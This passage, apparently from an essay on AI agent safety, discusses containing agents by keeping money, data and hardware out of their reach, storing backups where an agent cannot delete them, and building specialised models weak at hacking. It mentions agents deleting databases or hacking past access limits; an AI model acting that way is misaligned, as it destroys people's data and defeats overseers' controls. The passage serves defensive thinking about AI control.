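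The last limit is the strongest because it keeps the rest of the company's money out of the account instead of just blocking access to it. Bob can't steal that money from the account, however well he hacks. Likewise, an agent can't take a customer database from a computer that doesn't have a copy, or move a robot arm that nobody connected. An agent could still look for the money or the data elsewhere, so a company has to make sure that nothing on the agent's computer provides a way to reach them.

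Backups work in a similar way. They protect data even if an agent can delete the database, as long as it can't reach the copy. This is easier to ensure if the copy is on a disk in a cupboard than if it is in the same cloud account as the database, where Alexey Grigorev's automatic backups were stored.

Like Bengio and colleagues, Carlsmith suggests making systems specialised. An agent that excels at biology but is poor at hacking and persuasion could be as useful for curing cancer as a more general one. Ordinary limits on access would hold against it for longer, however good it became at biology, provided it stayed weak at the skills that defeat those limits. This is hard to arrange with current methods, which tend to produce models with broad abilities, and Carlsmith expects strong demand for general systems. It is especially hard for coding agents, because their job includes finding faults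 in software, a skill that is also useful for hacking.
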